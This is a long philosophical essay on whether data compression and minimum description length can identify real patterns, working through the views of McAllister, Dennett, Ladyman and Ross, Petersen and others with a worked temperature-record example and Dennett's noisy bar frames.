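McAllister tries to show that compression is not a sensible test of whether a pattern is real. He is arguing against Dennett and the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, who use economical description as one criterion. Suppose that a structure A causes a pattern P in a dataset, that other causes, B, produce the noise around P, and that Q is a bogus pattern, which nothing causes. If P gives the best compression of the data, the test correctly picks P. Now suppose that different causes, B′, replace B and are chosen so that Q accounts for more of the new dataset than P does. A still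 produces P, but Q now gives the best compression, so the test picks a bogus pattern.

A heater near the thermometer would have this effect. Suppose it makes the temperature swing 20 degrees either side of the average every ten hours. A ten-hour wave was a bogus pattern in the original record, but in the new one it has a variance of 200 and saves about 91,100 bits by itself. The yearly wave by itself now saves about 13,400 bits, down from 103,751.

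But the ten-hour wave is no longer bogus, because the heater causes it, so compression picks out a real pattern in the new dataset. The same problem arises for any B′ that reliably produces Q. If B′ imitated Q only by chance, the coincidence would have to be enormous, because a pattern fixed in advance rarely saves more than a few bits by luck. The test has not rejected the yearly wave either, since it saves 164,464 bits with or without the heater once the hypothesis includes the other patterns.

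The argument does show that compression can miss real patterns. If the heater switched on and off at random, no curve could remove its effect, and the leftover variance would rise. If it rose far enough, MDL would leave the warming out of the description, even though its cause had not changed. So if a pattern doesn't help compress a particular dataset, that is weak evidence that the pattern has no cause.

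### Whether measurements compress at all

McAllister (2003) had earlier attacked compression more directly, claiming in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data* that empirical datasets are incompressible. He argued that each data point depends partly on perturbations, such as friction or stray vibrations, that follow no pattern. In his view, scientific laws pick out patterns that the data contain with a certain amount of noise, rather than compressing the data.

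The philosopher Billy Wheeler sets out the arguments behind this claim, including a historical one, in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws* (2019). In 1884 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, and it agreed with his data to within one part in 40,000. McAllister called this agreement impressive but denied that the formula compressed the data, because it did not reproduce them exactly.

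A formula that accurate still gives roughly the first 15 binary digits of each wavelength, so a sender needs to list only the rest. With a handful of wavelengths, the saving might hardly make up for the bits needed to state the formula and its constant, but every further wavelength saves about 15 more bits.

Another argument is that raw data pass statistical tests of randomness, but Wheeler points out that they fail the simplest one, which requires every digit to be equally common. In many collections of physical measurements, the first digit is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time, a regularity called Benford's law. A code that uses this regularity saves about 0.3 bits per number. McAllister attributed it to scientists' choice of units, but converting numbers that follow Benford's law to other units leaves the proportions the same.

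McAllister also argued that if data were compressible, scientists would learn nothing from repeating a measurement. The temperature record is a counterexample, since each reading still takes 6.4 bits to state under the best description.

In 2005 Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe replied that scientists routinely compress empirical data. According to Wheeler, they cited dozens if not hundreds of papers that apply minimum message length to subjects such as protein structure, psychiatry and wildfire prediction, and called each one a counterexample. In *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data* (2005), McAllister answered that these messages still contain each data point's distance from the curve. He called this "enumerative compression", as distinct from algorithmic compression. He added that if the universe contains infinitely many data points, the list of distances is also infinite,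 so the message is no shorter than before.

Wheeler objects that nobody has established that the universe is infinite. Even if it is infinite, the reply fails, because a sender can compare bits per reading. The temperature record takes 8.3 bits per reading without any patterns and 6.4 with all three, and the difference would be nearly the same for a longer record from the same source. The distinction between two kinds of compression also fails, because a program may contain a list. A program that combines a curve with the distances from it and prints the data exactly is an ordinary program. If it is shorter than the data, the data are compressible by the standard definition.

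McAllister's claim is nonetheless close to true of what remains after the pattern is removed. Nearly all the bits in the best description of the temperature record encode noise that no program is likely to compress.

### Effective complexity

In a separate 2003 paper, McAllister raised multiple patterns as a problem for effective complexity, a measure that the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it leaves out a string's random detail. To calculate it, someone first decides which other strings are similar to the given one and assigns each a probability. The effective complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest description of the regularities that these strings share.

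McAllister objected that a string has no unique set of relevant regularities, so its effective complexity has no unique value. For the temperature record, the extra parameters take 16.4 bits if only the yearly wave counts as a regularity, 32.8 if both waves do, and 41.0 if the warming is also included. He concluded that Kolmogorov complexity is the better measure of information.

Defenders of effective complexity can accept the objection and make the measure relative to a context, which includes the theory in use and the features that make two strings similar. Once someone has specified the context well enough, the measure can have a unique value. That value reflects the investigation as well as the string, so someone who studies only the seasons would rightly get a different value from someone who studies the whole climate.

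This answer preserves the measure, but McAllister is still right that the data alone do not determine its value. One way to reduce the dependence on context, based on MDL, is to count as regular whatever is in the first part of the shortest total description. For the temperature record, that gives 41.0 bits. The value still depends on which hypotheses and codes are allowed, but no longer on which cycle interests the investigator.

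### Several patterns from one dataset

McAllister's description of scientific practice still holds despite these objections. Scientists take several patterns from the same data, and the patterns leave different amounts of noise. Botanists who measure how evergreen conifers reflect light, an indicator of photosynthesis, find daily, multi-day and seasonal patterns. McAllister reports that they trace each pattern to a different process in the leaves. He also describes how the astronomer Elizabeth Griffin reused old recordings of starlight. The original observers had dismissed the marks of ozone in the Earth's atmosphere as noise, but Griffin used them to study how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century.

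His example of sea level shows how the noise can vary. The Earth's rotation makes the sea surface an ellipsoid, about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles. Differences in gravity make the surface about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents, winds and differences in water density produce smaller variations, and the sea is about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end.

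McAllister says that the more complex, small-scale patterns leave less noise than the ellipsoid. This is true only of descriptions that also include the ellipsoid, since a map of the local variations alone would miss the 20 kilometres. The example is then a series of increasingly detailed descriptions of one surface. The ellipsoid is good enough for someone who needs heights to the nearest kilometre, but not for an engineer comparing the two ends of the canal.

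## The view that valid patterns depend on the observer's tolerance

Dennett would accept both the engineer's description of the sea and that of the person who rounds to the nearest kilometre. He agrees with McAllister that one dataset can contain several real patterns with different amounts of noise, but he has a test that most strings fail. A pattern exists in some data if the data have a description shorter than the bit map (his term for the plain copy), whether or not anyone has found that description.

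The description must also belong to a system that could describe any data of the same kind. Otherwise a sender could call the six printed frames A to F and transmit each one with a single letter. Dennett points out that a system with a name for every possible frame of 900 dots needs names as long as the bit map.

### How noise uses up the saving

Without noise, each of the ten rows in Dennett's frames would alternate between ten black dots and ten white ones. The noise reverses 1% of the dots in frame D, 10% in B, 25% in A and C, 33% in E and 50% in F (Dennett's paper, reprinted in Bedau and Humphreys, *Emergence*, 2008).

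Suppose a sender needs 20 bits to describe the bars and 10 bits to give the number of wrong dots. The table gives the total length for both ways of recording exceptions described earlier (a list of positions and the coin code). The bit map takes 900 bits.

| Frame | Wrong dots | Bars plus a list of positions | Bars plus the coin code |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (1%) | 9 | 120 bits | 103 bits |
| B (10%) | 90 | 930 bits | 452 bits |
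| A and C (25%) | 225 | 2,280 bits | 760 bits |
| E (33%) | 297 | 3,000 bits | 853 bits |
| F (50%) | 450 | 4,530 bits | 930 bits |

Dennett describes the exceptions as a list and says that for F the result is slightly longer than the bit map. That is true of the coin code, but a literal list would make F's description five times as long as the bit map, and even B's would be no shorter than the bit map. This doesn't affect his conclusion, because the test only requires that some shorter description exist, and the coin code provides one for every frame except F.

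With these figures, mentioning the bars no longer shortens the description of a 900-dot frame once about 39% of the dots are wrong. The limit depends on the size of the frame, which Dennett treats as part of a much larger body of data. At 45% noise, knowing the bars saves about 6 bits on 900 dots, fewer than are needed to state them. On 9,000 dots it saves 65 bits, roughly twice the number needed. The same process can therefore produce a small dataset without the pattern and a large one with it.

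At 50% noise, a larger frame doesn't help because each dot is as likely to be wrong as right. Dennett admits that anyone who knows how the program works will want to say that F contains the bars too. He resists this because he thinks a pattern must be something an observer could in principle recognise.

Dennett's own test may give a different result for F. The reversed dots came from a computer's random number generator, which he notes is a short program whose output looks random. A description could reproduce F exactly by stating the bars, the generator and its starting value. If that description took fewer than 900 bits, F would contain a real pattern by his definition, and the bars would be part of it.

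### What depends on the observer

Dennett argues that a pattern can exist without anyone noticing it. If someone cut frame B into groups of four dots and wrote each group as one of sixteen symbols, few people would see anything regular in the result, because groups of four don't line up with bars ten dots wide. Creatures with other senses or interests might find the regularity easily, and Dennett says it would have been there all along.

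Observers' tolerance for error matters when they choose among the patterns that pass the test. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the bars and expects many errors, as in frame E. Brown has found a progression in what Jones calls noise, and expects to be wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that his own is simpler to use and earns him just as much.

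Suppose a bookmaker accepts even-money bets of one dollar. Jones wins 67 bets in 100 and gains 34 dollars, while Brown wins 95 and gains 90. But Brown has to calculate more for each bet. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one, Jones earns more.

The total length of a description doesn't include this difference in effort. For a frame of 900 dots, the coin code takes about 565 fewer bits at 5% noise than at 33%, so Brown's description is shorter if he can state his progression in fewer bits than that. Each additional dot adds about 0.63 bits to his advantage, so in a long enough series his pattern would be the better one under MDL. Dennett doesn't dispute that Brown's pattern predicts more, but he denies that this makes Jones's pattern an illusion. He thinks the choice between them depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort a person can spare.

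People rarely make this choice deliberately. Dennett thinks evolution and culture have mostly made it for them. He borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird has to track each insect, while an anteater can treat a patch of ground as more or less full of ants. Scientists also accept errors in return for simplicity when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday engineering.

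### Why no further fact decides

Brown's pattern in the betting example includes Jones's, so the two do not conflict. Dennett does describe a conflict when he discusses beliefs, the main subject of his paper. People predict one another's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires, and he argues that these are real in the same way as the bars.

In this example, Brown and Jones each interpret the behaviour of a woman called Ella. Their interpretations agree in outline, but they dismiss different parts of her behaviour as noise. When their predictions differ, each man is sometimes right, and there may be no regularity in these results that would help either of them improve.

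Brown might predict that Ella will kill herself, and Jones that she will not. If she does, Brown is right about the most important question. But Jones can count it as one of the errors he expected, just as Brown does when he is wrong about whether Ella will order steak or lobster. Evidence from the last moments before her death would probably have favoured Brown's prediction. But to use that evidence in advance, either man would have had to study the details of her brain and body, which both had ignored to keep prediction manageable.

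Dennett concludes that both patterns may be equally real, with "no deeper fact of the matter" to decide between them. An interpretation can still be wrong, for example if its defender has to invent ever stranger beliefs to explain away its failures. But two interpretations might both stay simple and reliable in the long run and still disagree about important cases.

The argument depends on what beliefs are. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought they are structures in the brain, written in a kind of internal language. If so, one interpretation might match those structures better than the other, and that would be a further fact. Dennett holds that everyday prediction can succeed without such structures, because many small processes can together produce behaviour that looks orderly, but he doesn't claim to have refuted Fodor.

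Dennett illustrates this with a second way to make bars. A program scatters black dots most densely around five evenly spaced positions, then repeatedly picks a small vertical group of three dots and gives all three the majority's colour. This gradually sharpens the edges of the dense regions, although the program never draws any bars. Someone who looks closely at the edges can distinguish these frames from the original ones, but Dennett thinks it can still be rational to ignore the difference and describe both as bars.

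Even without an internal language, an observer might do better by using both interpretations of Ella. Suppose Brown and Jones answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about her. They agree on 800 and are right about 760 of those, and each is right about half of the other 200, so each is right 860 times in total. Given either man's answers, the coin code needs about 584 bits to record what Ella did. Someone with both sets of answers knows which questions are doubtful and needs only about 429 bits.

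The second interpretation also takes bits to state, but with enough questions it would save at least that many. The best description would then include both patterns, without making either man right about the 200 questions on which they disagree. Dennett's claim still holds in this form, but his example doesn't show that an observer must choose between the patterns.

The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of Dennett's essays, describes a method for building the smallest model that predicts as well as any pattern in the signal can. It says nobody had yet proved that this model is unique. A proof would identify a best predictor, but Jones would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a pattern that is easier to use.

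### Ladyman and Ross's definition

Dennett's paper influenced the general theory of what exists that Ladyman and Ross set out in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. McAllister reports that they thought Dennett's account counted too many patterns as real and made a pattern's reality depend on how much noise an observer tolerates. They wanted a definition that avoided both problems.

According to their definition, a real pattern must meet two conditions:

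1. It is projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about cases nobody has yet observed.
2. It has a model that carries information about some pattern P more economically than a bit map of P does, and no physically possible device could project P from another real pattern of lower logical depth.

Logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in the 1980s, is roughly the number of steps a computer needs to produce a string from its shortest program. A million digits of π are deeper than a million coin tosses because their short program takes many steps, while a computer can copy out the tosses. Depth therefore reflects the effort of calculation that Jones complained about, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores.

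The measure is poorly suited to the comparison with a bit map, because printing a stored copy takes very few steps. Read literally, the condition would exclude most compressed descriptions. McAllister treats it as a version of Dennett's demand for economical description, which seems to be what Ladyman and Ross intended.

McAllister objects that the last part of the definition leaves at most one real pattern in any dataset. He argues that if two patterns encode the same data, the one that is less deep or more economical disqualifies the other. He calls this restriction a matter of convenience because Ladyman and Ross give no reason to think that only one pattern in a dataset has a cause.

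The definition McAllister quotes doesn't have this consequence. It excludes a pattern only if a simpler one can make the same predictions. In the temperature record, a device that computes the yearly wave cannot project the difference between noon and midnight, so the daily wave remains real. The condition would exclude a daily wave with an arbitrary wiggle added, because the plain wave projects the daily cycle just as well. His conclusion follows only if P always stands for the whole dataset.

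Jones and Brown would also both keep their patterns. The bars are simpler, but they don't predict when the noise will come, so they cannot replace Brown's pattern. Brown's pattern is presumably deeper, so it cannot disqualify the bars. On this reading, both patterns are real regardless of anyone's tolerance for noise, and the definition removes only redundant patterns.

Ladyman's later work also makes McAllister's reading unlikely. Ladyman and McAllister both have chapters in *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, a 2026 MIT Press collection edited by Ross, Petersen and Tyler Millhouse. In a University of Arizona interview, *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Millhouse says the book grew out of a 2022 conference at the Santa Fe Institute. Dennett had planned to respond briefly to each chapter, but he died before he could.

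In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman says that many real patterns exist at different scales and in different domains. Engineers can describe an iron bar as continuous matter, while physicists can describe it as a lattice of atoms. The gas laws use three quantities to describe a system with around 10²³ degrees of freedom, or independent ways its state can vary. The gas laws fail when only a few particles occupy a vast space, but the particles and the laws governing them remain. Ladyman says that anyone who ignores the larger-scale patterns misses something about reality.

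These examples do not directly answer an objection about a single dataset, because the different descriptions of the bar rest on different measurements. But Ladyman doesn't think we should usually use one dataset to settle what is real. He argues that in science, a real object shows up in several kinds of measurement. Many scientists accepted that atoms exist only after independent methods in physics and chemistry agreed on how many there are in a given amount of matter.

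The observer's purpose still plays a part in Ladyman's account. He quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who called a body a "material particle" if the distances between its parts don't matter to the investigation. A planet can therefore be a particle for one purpose and not for another. But the world also limits which descriptions work. For example, classical mechanics is useless for electrons whatever the investigator wants. Dennett could similarly say that a person decides how much noise to tolerate, but that tolerating a pattern's errors doesn't make it predict well.

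McAllister disagrees about prediction. Every pattern fits new data with some amount of noise, so he thinks a failed prediction only shows that the noise is larger than expected. He overlooks the difference between a higher error rate and no predictive value. If Jones's error rate rises from 33% to 40%, he can still make money at even odds, but at 50% he does no better than guessing, whatever anyone's tolerance for noise.

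McAllister also complains that using the phrase "physically possible device" means relying on current physics to decide what exists. Ladyman explains that the 2007 definition refers to perspectives because a theory's users are part of the world, cannot fully describe themselves in the theory, and need the means to receive information and compute with it. The complaint has force if the aim is to identify real patterns before accepting any science, as McAllister requires, but Ladyman and Ross start from what science has already found.

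### Models that do not reproduce the data

In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Millhouse questions whether compression justifies the patterns that scientists use. According to Millhouse, Dennett treats a simple, large-scale model as a compressed representation of a system's detailed behaviour. Millhouse argues that what data scientists do doesn't fit this account well, which weakens the usual argument that a model's simplicity is evidence of a pattern in the details.

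The gas laws relate pressure, volume and temperature, but nobody can recover the motions of 10²³ molecules from those three quantities. Ladyman accepts that most scientific patterns are lossy in this way and give only approximate or probabilistic behaviour. But if a summary leaves out most of the data, as "about 10 °C" does for the temperature record, its shortness alone does not show that it describes a valid pattern.

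A defender of compression can change what counts as the data. If the receiver already knows the volume and temperature of a gas in each of a thousand experiments, the gas laws shorten the list of pressures. This is a two-part code, but it shows a pattern in the pressures, whereas Dennett's argument depends on a pattern in the detailed behaviour of the molecules.

According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, Millhouse's *Really Real Patterns* (2021) proposes that a pattern is less real the more complex an interpretation it requires. Millhouse's example of a spurious pattern comes from researchers who scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. They did this to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data.

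Code lengths suggest why such a result means little. Suppose a scanner divides a brain into 8,192 small volumes and a researcher reports whichever one gives the best match. Naming that volume takes 13 bits, and a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 8,192 saves only 13 bits. Once the choice of volume counts as part of the interpretation, the apparent pattern saves nothing.

Millhouse's idea also ranks Dennett's frames by how real their bars are, if an interpretation is a set of instructions for turning a frame into perfect bars. With the coin code, the corrections range from about 73 bits for D to 823 for E. For F they take as many bits as the frame itself, and corrections of that length could turn any frame into bars. The bars are therefore most real in D and not real in F. Someone who wants a yes-or-no answer about whether the bars in E are real must still decide how complex an interpretation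 to accept.

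## The view that the several patterns are parts of one best description

Petersen agrees with McAllister that scientists can study several patterns in one dataset, and with the defenders of MDL that the dataset has one best description. He thinks the patterns worth studying are parts of that description. His larger aim is a theory of explanation. Unificationist philosophers hold that people explain events by fitting them into wider regularities, and Petersen uses compression to define what counts as a regularity.

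### Proper and partial explanations

Petersen treats the data as a binary string x and fixes a general-purpose computer, U. A description of the data is a pair (p, n), where p is a program for U and n is the input p needs to print x exactly. He calls n the noise term, although it may contain further patterns.

- A program p is a pattern in x if, with some input n, it prints x and the pair (p, n) is shorter than x.
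- The proper explanation, p*, is the program in the shortest possible pair. If several pairs tie for shortest, it is the shortest program among them.
- A pattern p is a partial explanation if K(p*|p) < K(p*), meaning that someone who already has p needs fewer bits to state p*.

The difference K(p*) − K(p*|p) is the amount of information that p provides about p*, or I(p : p*) for short.

Petersen's formula for p* contains a slip. It requires p* to be no longer than the program in any pair that prints x, however long the pair is. Almost no program would qualify, because a tiny program can print x by copying its input, which can be the whole dataset. His prose makes clear that he is comparing only the shortest pairs.

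The last definition is there because some patterns compress data without explaining them. For example, a long string with more 1s than 0s is compressible, but the excess of 1s doesn't explain why there are more 1s. Petersen would accept the excess as an explanation only if nothing deeper explained it, as in a universe consisting of a single biased coin.

A daily temperature cycle may not sound like an explanation either, since the Earth's rotation explains the cycle. Petersen answers that the example leaves out all evidence except the temperature record. He expects the basic patterns in all the available data to be the laws of physics. He compares p* to the philosopher Peter Railton's "ideal explanatory text", a complete account of which any actual explanation gives only a part.

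### Room for different noise tolerances

In the artificial temperature record, the best description contains the yearly wave, the daily wave and the warming. Someone who can accept a typical error of 4 degrees may use the yearly wave alone, which leaves an error of about 3.5 degrees. Someone who needs errors below 3 degrees must add the daily wave, which reduces the typical error to 2 degrees. Both people are using parts of the same description. Petersen gives this answer to McAllister's demand that a method be able to take a preset tolerance into account. He denies that his answer allows every pattern, because a pattern must still shorten the data when its noise term is included, and must provide information about p*.

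Tolerance alone doesn't determine which pattern a person studies. A climate scientist who looks only at the warming leaves 62.000 of the 62.005 units of variance unexplained because warming is her subject, not because she can tolerate large errors. Petersen allows for this too, since he thinks researchers concentrate on different parts of p* for practical reasons.

McAllister had anticipated the suggestion that the best model is the sum of the patterns. He objected that anyone can keep dividing the remainder into further patterns, so their sum would be the dataset itself. Petersen replies that compression cannot go on forever, because the description of the noise term that goes with p* cannot be shortened by more than an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the data's length. In the temperature record, the last pattern that compresses the data leaves a variance of 4. McAllister's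 objection holds for patterns in his broader sense, but not for patterns that compress the data.

McAllister also argued that the evidence for a single cause is the pattern it produces, not the sum of all the patterns. Petersen accepts this and says that scientists who isolate one pattern are studying a partial explanation. He rejects only the conclusion that the daily and yearly models are equally close to the truth. He thinks both are parts of the truth and that one may be a bigger part.

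Weinberger (2024) calls this rebuttal compelling in *Jonah Schupbach and David Glass's Conjunctive Explanations*, a review of the book that contains Petersen's chapter. The rebuttal defeats the charge that compression can find only one pattern, but the definitions are less secure, as the temperature record will show.

### How far two patterns compete

Petersen also proposes a measure of how far two patterns p and q compete:

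(I(p : p*) + I(q : p*) − I(pq : p*)) / min(I(p : p*), I(q : p*)).

Here pq is the two programs joined. The numerator is the information they share, and the denominator is the information from the less informative program. The result is 0 if each program provides information that the other lacks, and 1 if one adds nothing to the other.

The table applies this to the temperature record, counting only the bits for the parameters of the waves and the warming.

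| Patterns compared | Information from one | Information from the other | Information from both | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly wave; daily wave | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32.8 | 0 |
| Yearly wave with warming; daily wave with warming | 24.6 | 24.6 | 41.0 | 0.33 |
| Yearly wave; yearly wave with warming | 16.4 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 1 |

Petersen discusses the cases in the top and bottom rows, saying that a person might choose the plain yearly model for its simplicity or the one with warming for its accuracy, but would never use both. The two yearly models don't contradict each other, so "competition" here means redundancy. Schupbach and Glass had suggested that competition is a matter of degree and that hypotheses can compete directly or through the evidence. The measure reflects degrees of competition, but Petersen finds it unclear what direct competition between explanations would be.

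The zero in the top row depends on leaving out the instructions for drawing a wave. Suppose it takes 50 bits to define a sine function. Each wave then provides 66.4 bits about p*, but the two together provide only 82.8 because they share the definition. Their competition rises to 0.75, although the cycles are unchanged. Petersen sets small constants aside, but here the constant is larger than the information specific to the waves. Treating common routines as known in advance would bring the competition back to zero.

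The measure can also be negative. Suppose p* contains a random string of 100 binary digits. One pattern contains a different random string, and another records, digit by digit, whether the two strings agree. Neither pattern alone provides any information about the 100 digits, but together they determine all of them. If each pattern also provides a little information of its own, the measure is negative.

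### The warming trend

The warming belongs to the best description of the temperature record, but by itself it takes more bits to state than it saves. If a pattern must give a net saving by itself, the warming is not a pattern and therefore cannot be a partial explanation, even though it provides 8.2 bits of information about p*.

Read literally, Petersen's definition counts the warming as a pattern, because it compares a whole program with a plain copy of the data. Copying each reading to a tenth of a degree takes nine bits, or 788,400 bits for the whole record. A program that states an average, the warming and a bell-shaped distribution of noise needs about 731,100 bits, plus its decoding instructions, so it is a pattern. But it qualifies only because of the average and the distribution. A program that stated a cooling of 0.245 °C instead would be only about 20 bits longer and would still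 count. It would even be a partial explanation, since changing the sign of the cooling gives the warming.

A better test is how many bits a pattern saves when added to a description that already contains the others. With both cycles included, the warming passes easily, while the cooling would make the message about 244 bits longer. But the result depends on which other patterns are included, and the warming would fail if the description contained only the daily wave. A false pattern can also pass if the description is already wrong. For example, adding a warming of 0.49 °C to a description with both cycles and a cooling of 0.245 °C would save about 315 bits by correcting for the mistaken cooling.

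The comparison should therefore be with the best description, p*. On this version of the definition, a pattern counts if removing it from p* makes the total description longer. A pattern's power to compress a dataset still depends on everything else in the data, as McAllister complains, but the other regular causes no longer count as noise when someone judges the pattern.

This repair assumes that p* has removable parts. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, an essay about how two ideal data compressors could come to share the same categories, points out that MDL theory usually ignores the internal structure of programs. The program for the artificial record adds three curves, so its parts are obvious. A program that simulated the Sun, the Earth and the atmosphere might produce both cycles from one set of equations, with no separate line for either. Petersen's original condition handles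 this case better, because a yearly wave could still make the simulation's figures for the Earth's orbit easier to state, and so provide information about p* without being part of it.

### Comparing patterns without the best description

No program can find p* for arbitrary data, so scientists usually cannot know whether a pattern provides information about it. Petersen replies that any theory that requires explanations to be true carries a similar risk. He adds that compressing patterns are rare, so finding one is some evidence of being on the right track. He suggests comparing two patterns in practice by checking how much their savings on the data overlap, or whether one helps compress the other's noise term. The two cycles pass the noise-term test, since each describes something in the other's noise term.

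Petersen also says that two such patterns will together save about as much as the sum of their separate savings. In the earlier table, the separate savings of the two cycles add up to 112,448 bits, but together they save 173,087. With these savings, the competition formula gives about −7, far outside the range from 0 to 1.

His own example of a daily pattern uses a different code, which produces the opposite error. The program divides the record into days and uses a daily curve for the hours within each day, but encodes each day's average temperature as noise. On the artificial record, this saves about 158,000 bits over the description with no patterns, because the 3,650 daily averages already contain the seasons. The yearly wave saves about 104,000 bits by itself. The separate savings add up to 262,000 bits, but the two waves together save only 173,000. The formula now gives about 0.86,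 which would make the cycles nearly redundant.

With this code, the yearly wave still shortens the list of daily averages by about 15,000 bits, so testing whether each pattern compresses the other's noise gives the right answer under both codes. The total savings don't reliably show whether two patterns belong together, because they depend on how the code handles whatever a pattern leaves out.

Glass and Schupbach (2024), in *Conjunctive Explanations*, approach the same question through probability. Two explanations are always less likely to both be right than either one is alone, but the paper sets out conditions under which accepting both is still the better choice. Code lengths give a simple version of this trade-off. Adding the daily wave to the yearly one takes 16.4 bits, equivalent to making the hypothesis 87,600 times less probable before anyone sees the data, but it shortens the description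 of the readings by 69,369 bits.

### What belongs in the program

Petersen says in a footnote that several pairs usually tie for the shortest length. A programmer can write a number into the program or have the program read it from the input, and the total length may be the same. The size of the daily swing, for instance, takes 8.2 bits in either place. Petersen breaks the tie by choosing the pair with the shortest program.

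That rule rewards moving as much as possible into the input. The program could read in the size and timing of both waves, then their periods, and then the instruction to use waves. In the end it could be an interpreter, a short program that runs its input as another program. Everything specific to the temperature record would then be in n. The yearly wave would provide no information about p*, so it would no longer be a partial explanation.

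An interpreter might make the pair a few bits longer, which would exclude it from the tie. But that depends on the choice of U, and Petersen neglects differences of that size elsewhere. His account therefore needs to restrict what can count as the program part.

In *Real patterns and indispensability*, the philosophers Suñé and Martínez describe a two-part code with such a restriction. The first part specifies a finite set of strings that includes the data, and the second gives only the data's position in a list of that set. An interpreter doesn't specify a finite set. A sender could try to use the set of everything the interpreter prints from inputs of a certain length, but no short program can list that set and then stop, because it can't determine which inputs will make the interpreter run forever.

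### Partial patterns and accidents

Suñé and Martínez don't think such a code shows what a pattern is. It recovers all the regularity in a dataset, whereas scientists usually study a small part of that regularity. One of their examples is CpG islands, stretches of DNA where the base cytosine is unusually often followed by guanine. Biologists who study gene regulation have examined these islands closely, but no one could reconstruct a genome from a complete map of them.

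Their other objection is that scientific patterns often include accidents. In about 10% of the genome of the worm *C. elegans*, short runs of the bases adenine and thymine recur roughly every ten bases. These clusters, called PATCs, seem to help inserted genes stay active in regions that would otherwise silence them. Suñé and Martínez say the spacing of ten instead of twenty and the choice of these two bases are probably partly accidental. They conclude that model selection would treat these features as noise, although geneticists include them when they study the clusters.

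The objection about partial patterns is sound if the only output is a single model, and Petersen's partial explanations are one way to answer it. The objection about accidents mixes two meanings of "noise". A spacing that recurs throughout a tenth of a genome is a regularity, even if it evolved by chance. A program can state the spacing once and use it for every cluster, so the spacing would be part of the pattern in an MDL description. The noise would be the small irregularities in individual clusters. If geneticists also care about those, their topic includes something that the best description leaves as noise.

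### Dispensable patterns

Suñé and Martínez want a test that accepts partial patterns but rejects redundant ones. They begin with an artificial dataset, D, made of two copies of a 600-megabyte random string, A, which consists of three 200-megabyte blocks. Suppose researchers have noticed only that the first block, A1, occurs twice. That is a real discovery about D, and someone who has A1 needs about 400 more megabytes to produce D, instead of 600. Let Q be A1 followed by 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits. Someone who has Q also needs about 400 more megabytes, but half of Q is useless.

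They argue that Ladyman and Ross's definition wrongly counts Q as real. On their reading, a simpler string disqualifies a pattern only if it can generate all of D, and no string shorter than about 600 megabytes can. McAllister had the opposite complaint, that the definition leaves too few real patterns.

Their replacement uses conditional complexity. A pattern Q that carries information about D is dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

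K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

The equation means that someone who has P gains nothing from having Q as well. The inequality requires P to be simpler than Q, so that two equivalent patterns don't disqualify each other. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one dataset and is not dispensable for that dataset. Q is therefore dispensable in favour of A1. A1 and the full string A are both still real, because A1 is simpler and A carries information that A1 lacks.

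This criterion fills a gap in Petersen's account. Suppose a program states the yearly wave followed by a thousand irrelevant decimal digits. The digits take about 3,300 bits, so the program still saves some 100,000 bits. It also provides as much information about p* as the plain wave does, so it is a partial explanation by Petersen's definition. Under Suñé and Martínez's criterion, the plain wave makes the longer program dispensable. The warming also meets the criterion, even if it doesn't compress the record by itself, because having the trend reduces the number of bits needed to produce the record by about 8.

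The criterion is too generous in another way, because K(D|P) doesn't include the bits needed to state P. A run of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no pattern. But someone who has the first half needs only half as many bits to produce the whole run, and no simpler string would help as much, so the first half counts as a real pattern. Suñé and Martínez admit that an artificial dataset made of two copies of any random string would make that string a real pattern, and they require datasets to come from actual research. But real measurements also contain noise. In the temperature record, a list of the first year's random deviations would count as a real pattern for the same reason as the first half of the coin tosses.

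Petersen's requirement that a pattern must save more bits than it takes to state would exclude both lists, but not arbitrary pieces of a genuine regularity. Any long stretch of A occurs twice in D, so a program can store it once and print it twice, and no simpler string carries the same information. A has more than 10¹⁹ such stretches, and nearly all would be real patterns by both tests. The tests exclude useless additions to a pattern, but they do not determine where one pattern ends and the next begins.

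## What happens to the best description as the allowed noise changes

One way to look for boundaries between patterns is to limit how many bits the pattern may take, find the best description under that limit, and then raise the limit step by step. Kolmogorov proposed this in 1974 but left only a short abstract. Vereshchagin and Vitányi later worked out the theory in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*.

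In this theory, a model of a string x is a finite set S of strings that includes x. Its complexity, K(S), is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S and then halts. Once the receiver has the list, the sender can identify x by its position, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in S. For the earlier run of coin tosses, S could contain every binary string of 10,000 digits with exactly 2,000 ones. Specifying the run's position in that list takes 7,213 bits, close to the 7,219 that the coin code needed.

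Kolmogorov's structure function gives the fewest bits that the position can take if the model has complexity a or less:

h_x(a) = min{log|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ a}.

The allowance a limits the bits used to describe the pattern, and h_x(a) is the noise left over. An investigator can also fix the number of bits of noise and use the curve to find the simplest pattern that leaves no more than that.

A model and a position together describe x completely, so a + h_x(a) cannot be less than K(x), apart from a small constant. The curve therefore never goes below the line K(x) − a, which Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the sufficiency line. The curve also falls by at least about one bit for every bit added to a, because a sender can always use the extra bits to copy the first digits of the position into the model. Each copied digit halves the set but does not shorten the total description.

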